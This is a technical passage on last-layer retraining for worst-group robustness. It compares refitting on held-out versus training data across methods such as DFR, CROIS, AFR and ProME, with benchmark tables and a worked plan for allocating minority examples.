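$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/(1+a)}$$

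With $a=½$ and $A=B$, the best share to hold out is half. If the features depend on minority examples four times as strongly as the refit does, the best share is 28%, and in the reverse case it is 72%. The exact share matters little near the optimum. With $A=B$, holding out 30% instead of half raises the reducible error by 7%, but holding out 5% nearly doubles it.

For pretrained networks, $A$ is probably small. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) still worked well on CelebA when the features were trained without any blond men. A Waterbirds experiment in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) also suggests that useful features take little training. After two passes through the data, a network had 13.5% worst-group validation accuracy, but refitting its last layer brought worst-group test accuracy to 85.5%. The fully trained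 network reached 89.6% after the same refit. Features limit accuracy much more without pretraining, as DFR's poor result on Waterbirds showed.

### Why examples from training are poor for refitting

It would be convenient to refit the last layer on the training set itself and hold out nothing. The trouble is that a large network can memorize its minority examples. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training set and compared its accuracy on those images with its accuracy on the other 30%:

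| Group | Images used in training | New images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird, land | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbird, water | 100% | 76.7% |
| Waterbird, land | 100% | 44.4% |
| Waterbird, water | 100% | 90.8% |

This network's results on its training images show no weakness to correct. The problem appears on the new images, even though only 18 of them show waterbirds on land.

Memorized examples also have little effect on the refit. With two classes and the logistic loss, example $i$ contributes the following gradient to the last layer's weights:

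$$-(1-\hat p_i)\,y_i z_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $z_i$ is the feature list. A memorized bird with $\hat p_i = 0.999$ has a factor of 0.001, while a misclassified new bird with $\hat p_i = 0.1$ has a factor of 0.9. Giving the memorized bird 100 times the weight would still leave it with about a ninth of the influence.

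Retraining the last layer from a random initialization avoids the small gradients, but the features are still unrepresentative. They include whatever the network used to memorize those training images, and the new layer can rely on it too.

LaBonte and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer on the whole training set with class balancing. Worst-group accuracy differed from the original network's by −1.6 to +1.7 points on the four standard datasets, which is within the noise.

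### Training on 95% and refitting on 5%

LaBonte and colleagues then asked whether a fixed training set is better used whole or divided. They trained a network on a random 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with class balancing in both stages. They used no group annotations and tuned no settings. They also repeated the experiment after adding half of the validation set to the training data. These are the worst-group accuracies:

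| Data and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training set, ERM on everything | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Training set, 95/5 | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |
| With half of validation, ERM on everything | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| With half of validation, 95/5 | 83.1% | 71.3% | 80.8% | 65.6% |

The paper calls this a "free lunch" and reports gains of up to 17 points on three datasets, with a loss on MultiNLI. In the detailed results above, however, the largest gain is 20.5 points, on CivilComments, and Waterbirds doesn't improve at all when only training data is available. The headline claim may come from another table in the paper, which is somewhat optimistic because it gives the best result from four splits. In that table, the largest gain is 17.7 points and Waterbirds rises to 77.4%.

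The Waterbirds result isn't surprising given the group counts. Five percent of the Waterbirds training set is about 240 images, including about three of waterbirds on land, while five percent of CelebA's training set includes about 69 images of blond men.

LaBonte and colleagues suggest that holding out 5% helps only if ordinary training does about as well without that data. They think MultiNLI fails this condition because its ERM network improved from 67.4% to 69.2% when they added validation data. That is weak evidence, since the standard deviations are about two points. Worst-group accuracy still fell to 64.7% when they used half of the validation set to refit a network trained on the full MultiNLI training set. That network had given up no training data, so the lost 5% can't explain much of the drop.

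They left open why the method works on the other datasets. Both parts of a random division have the same imbalance, so it isn't obvious why refitting on one of them should make the network more robust.

### An explanation that failed and one that fits

Hill and colleagues first looked for the answer in neural collapse, a phenomenon in which long training moves the features of every example toward the average for its class. Their hypothesis had three steps:

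1. The class averages mostly reflect the majority groups, so a last layer trained on collapsed features is biased.
2. Features don't collapse on held-out examples, so a refit can still use the differences between groups.
3. Gradient descent on the refit tends toward the maximum-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. In some settings, theory links this classifier to better worst-group accuracy.

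To test the first step, they measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ describes how much features vary within classes, $\Sigma_R$ describes how much the class averages differ, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Collapse would bring this number to zero. An exact calculation for the image networks would take about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes.

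The number didn't approach zero on any dataset, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It was also about the same size on training and held-out data, which contradicts the second step. The results didn't support the third step either. After ten times the usual number of refitting steps, the last layer still hadn't reached the maximum-margin solution, and a group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.53, though these came from only three training runs.

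Hill and colleagues concluded that the gains come mainly from better group balance in the second stage. The best evidence is their experiment with different group ratios, in which refitting helped substantially only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. They kept the comparison fair by letting the ERM network train on all the data, including the part held out for refitting. Refitting on a given mix also gave similar accuracies to training a whole network on that mix. Across mixes, the average correlation between the two was 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.75 on CelebA.

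With the datasets' natural imbalance and no class balancing, refitting never beat ERM by more than one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues attribute the 95/5 gains to the class-balanced sampling that LaBonte and colleagues used in both stages. This sampling can cause a collapse in full training on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with large gains, so the comparison network was unusually weak there and a class-balanced refit repaired it.

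Other figures in the earlier paper support this account. In the published results that LaBonte and colleagues list, class-balanced training with early stopping, which avoids the collapse, reached 78.9% on CivilComments and 76.8% on CelebA, close to the 80.7% and 74.1% from the 95/5 division. Unlike the 95/5 method, however, early stopping needed group annotations to choose the stopping point. MultiNLI is also consistent with this account, because its classes are already equal in size and class balancing has nothing to correct.

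Hill and colleagues tried dozens of combinations, and three of them, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter, but chance could also produce a few such results among so many comparisons.

Holding out an example makes it more valuable only if it is new to the network and the refit uses it in a better mix than the original training did.

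### How much of the training set to hold out

Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits (CROIS), the method of Nguyen and colleagues, meets both conditions. It divides the training set at random into two parts, trains a network by ERM on the first, and fine-tunes only the last layer on the second with Group DRO. Only the second part needs group annotations. The main setting is the share $p$ of the training set that goes to the second part.

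The table gives worst-group accuracy for several shares, averaged over three runs. The CivilComments results use sixteen groups.

| Training data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No refit (ERM) | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Same data as in the first stage | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| New data, 5% | – | 88.9% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
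| New data, 10% | 83.5% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| New data, 30% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| New data, 50% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Group DRO on the whole network | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |

Using new data makes a large difference on the first three datasets. On MultiNLI, refitting on seen examples gains 1.9 points over ERM, and refitting on a new 30% gains 11.9. On CivilComments, whether the data is new matters less, and the 5% result has a standard deviation of almost eight points.

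The effect of $p$ depends on the group counts. On Waterbirds, 10% of the training set contains about six waterbirds on land, and 30% contains about 17. On CelebA, even 5% contains about 69 blond men, so accuracy is already high at that size and changes little up to 30%. Accuracy is lower at 50% than at 30% on CelebA and MultiNLI, which suggests that the features start to get worse. The evidence is stronger on MultiNLI, where accuracy drops by 3.5 points and the standard deviations are at most one point.

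Average accuracy also declines as the split grows. On Waterbirds, increasing the split from 10% to 30% lowers average accuracy from 95.4% to 90.8% and narrows the accuracy gap from 11.9 points to 1.2. A little over half of that narrowing comes from higher worst-group accuracy, and the rest comes from lower average accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed surplus majority examples from the 30% split. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.6% on Waterbirds and rose from 88.9% to 89.7% on CelebA. Most majority examples could therefore have stayed in the training set without hurting the refit much.

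The refitting algorithm also affects accuracy. With the same features and the same 30% of MultiNLI, accuracy was 78.0% with Group DRO, 67.0% with group weighting, and 64.0% with groups cut to equal size. Applying Group DRO to the whole network instead of the last layer lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.2% to 79.8%.

These experiments used more annotated data than $p$ reflects, because they selected models on the standard validation set. The Waterbirds result with 17 waterbirds on land in the refit also used another 133 to select the model.

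### Training data against validation data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, compare the two sources of data for the last layer while keeping the features fixed. Their method trains a network without group annotations and saves it at several points. It then fits a group-balanced last layer to each saved version and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. In one experiment they fitted the layer on either the training set or the validation set, with ten random seeds:

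| Dataset | Smallest group, training | Smallest group, validation | Fitted on training data | Fitted on validation data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 133 | 73.80% | 92.48% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 182 | 87.61% | 89.44% |

Validation data is better than training data by 18.68 points on Waterbirds and by 1.83 on CelebA. Wang and colleagues conclude that validation annotations matter most when the training set has few minority examples. They found the same pattern on an artificial dataset of colored digits, where the advantage of validation data disappeared as the smallest training group grew.

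However, the Waterbirds comparison changes several things at once. The validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, and its backgrounds don't follow the spurious correlation. Weighting the groups equally corrects the mix but doesn't add examples of the rare group. The network has also already been trained on the training images.

The difference is probably mainly because the network has already seen the training examples. CROIS reached 89.6% on Waterbirds by refitting on about 17 waterbirds on land that its network had not seen, drawn from the ordinary training distribution. ProME reached only 73.80% with 56 that its network had seen, although the two networks differ. The CelebA row also supports this explanation, since the training set has 7.6 times as many blond men as the validation set and still gives a worse last layer.

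The penalty for seen data may be so small on CelebA because ProME's network memorized less: it trained for about seven passes through the data, compared with 20 for CROIS. CROIS reached only 69.2% on CelebA when refit on seen data, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has varied the length of training to check.

### Holding out data without group annotations

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also takes its split from the training set, but doesn't need group annotations for the refit. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and retrain its last layer on the remaining 20%. Each example in the 20% has the weight

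$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gives the correct class and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on examples the network gets wrong. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

This weighting needs examples the network wasn't trained on. On the training set, $\hat p_i$ is close to 1 for nearly every image, so the weights would differ only between classes. On new images, the network fails mostly on minority groups, so images from those groups tend to get larger weights, without the need for group annotations. With $\gamma = 4.4$ on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land have 31% of the total weight.

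The balance is less useful than it looks, because a fifth of the Waterbirds training set includes only about 11 of these birds. Each would have about 80 times the weight of an average landbird on land. A standard measure of the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

For the published group weights, this is at most about 100, although the split has 959 images.

AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.9%, 88.3% and 74.7% for DFR. The shortfall is largest on CelebA because the network also does fairly badly on blond women, who far outnumber blond men, so most of the extra weight goes to women. With true group-balanced weights, the same split gave about 86% on CelebA.

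Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that training on 80% of the data may weaken the features slightly, but they found that the split ratio had little effect on performance. They still use annotated validation data to choose the penalty, the stopping point and $\gamma$.

Tuning seems to need very few annotations. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about five images, AFR came close to its best result, while DFR fitted to the same images did worse than ERM. So few images were probably enough for AFR because most settings work, as with the six images that were enough to tune SELF. On Waterbirds, every $\gamma$ from 0 to 30 beat ERM. Without tuning, a poor choice of $\gamma$ does more harm on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy after 100 refitting steps with no penalty was 81.1% with $\gamma=2$ and 61.0% with $\gamma=8$.

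### Using held-out examples twice

The held-out examples are needed both to refit the last layer and to choose settings. Splitting them in half between the two is simple but wasteful, because half of the minority examples are then not used for refitting.

A fixed division should probably give more examples to the refit, which usually needs more minority examples than choosing settings does. Equal halves make more sense for methods that have many settings or could badly overfit the calibration examples.

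Kirichenko and colleagues reduce the waste by refitting on both halves after choosing the penalty, but this leaves no held-out examples to evaluate the final model.

Cross-validation uses every held-out example for both fitting and scoring. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the examples into five parts, fits the last layer on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored once. With 133 waterbirds on land, each fit uses about 106 and the combined score uses all 133. The researcher then refits on all the held-out examples with the best setting. Five fits of a last layer take little time. The folds should be stratified by group, because with 13 minority examples, a random fold would have none about 5% of the time.

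Wang and colleagues choose their penalty this way and refit on the full validation set, but they then rank the saved networks by worst-group accuracy on the same examples used to fit the last layers. A network can therefore rank first because its features make those examples easy to overfit. Ranking by the cross-validated scores would be safer, and the procedure has already computed the fits this requires. The published accuracies come from a separate test set, so this flaw could lead to a worse choice of network but doesn't inflate them.

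To test CROIS with few annotations, Nguyen and colleagues used only small parts of the validation set. They trained the features on the full training set and used every annotated example for the refit. They kept no separate selection split, so they selected the model by its worst-group accuracy on those same examples. The group counts below are averages for random samples.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | Average | Worst group | Gap | Blond men | Average | Worst group | Gap |
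|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 27 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 2.0 | 36 | 90.8% | 89.6% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 13 | 93.0% | 88.2% | 4.8 | 18 | 91.6% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 7 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 0.9 | 9 | 87.8% | 87.3% | 0.5 |

With about 13 waterbirds on land, CROIS scored 88.2%, while Evidential Alignment scored 83.0%. Thirteen examples can therefore be enough to refit a last layer. CROIS starts from the old layer and, in this experiment, used much stronger penalties than usual, which limits how much it can fit chance features.

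The smallest splits have the narrowest accuracy gaps, but only because average accuracy falls. On Waterbirds, shrinking the split from 10% to 5% lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points and worst-group accuracy by 0.4.

Some of the tuning may have used more information than the table indicates. Weak penalties normally give higher accuracy on the fitted examples, yet the Waterbirds runs used strong ones, and the runs with the fewest examples used the strongest. The paper doesn't fully explain how these settings were chosen.

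None of these techniques lets the network learn features from the held-out examples. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher often chooses settings on held-out data and then trains the final model on all the data. Doing that here would produce a new network that memorizes the held-out examples, and the old last layer wouldn't match its features. Training five networks on different parts of the data doesn't help either, because each network has its own features and a single last layer can't combine them.

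### A worked allocation for 200 minority examples

Suppose a dataset has 20,000 examples in four groups. The smallest group has 200, and each of the others has at least 1,000. The allocation below assumes that

- the network is pretrained on similar data;
- every example has a correct group annotation, and the 200 are reasonably varied;
- the method is group-balanced last-layer retraining, with only the penalty to choose;
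- a separate test set exists.

A reasonable plan is to hold out 70 of the 200 and leave 130 for feature training. That is 35% of the group, close to the share that worked best for CROIS on three datasets. Holding out many more than 70 would probably add little, because the gains had already become small at similar counts for Evidential Alignment and DFR.

The split can take 200 examples from each of the other groups instead of 35%, which makes 670 in total with the 70 from the smallest group. A random split would need about 7,000 examples to include 70 from the smallest group. The stratified split makes the training set slightly more skewed, lowering the smallest group's share from 1.0% to 0.7%, but the refit is meant to correct that.

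Five-fold cross-validation can then choose the penalty. Each fit uses 56 examples from the smallest group, and the combined score uses all 70, so its standard error is about 3.6 points at 90% accuracy. Two fixed halves would leave 35 examples for fitting and 35 for scoring, with a standard error of 5.1 points. The final layer trains on all 70, and averaging several balanced draws uses the extra majority examples.

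The plan changes under different assumptions. A network trained from scratch probably needs more of the 200 minority examples to learn features, perhaps 150 or more. If only class labels exist, AFR could refit on a random fifth of the data, which would contain about 40 minority examples, and the refit doesn't require anyone to identify them. If there is no separate test set, some of the 200 must first be set aside for testing. Reserving 60 would give a standard error of 3.9 points at 90% accuracy and leave 140, so about 50 could go to the split and 90 to feature training.
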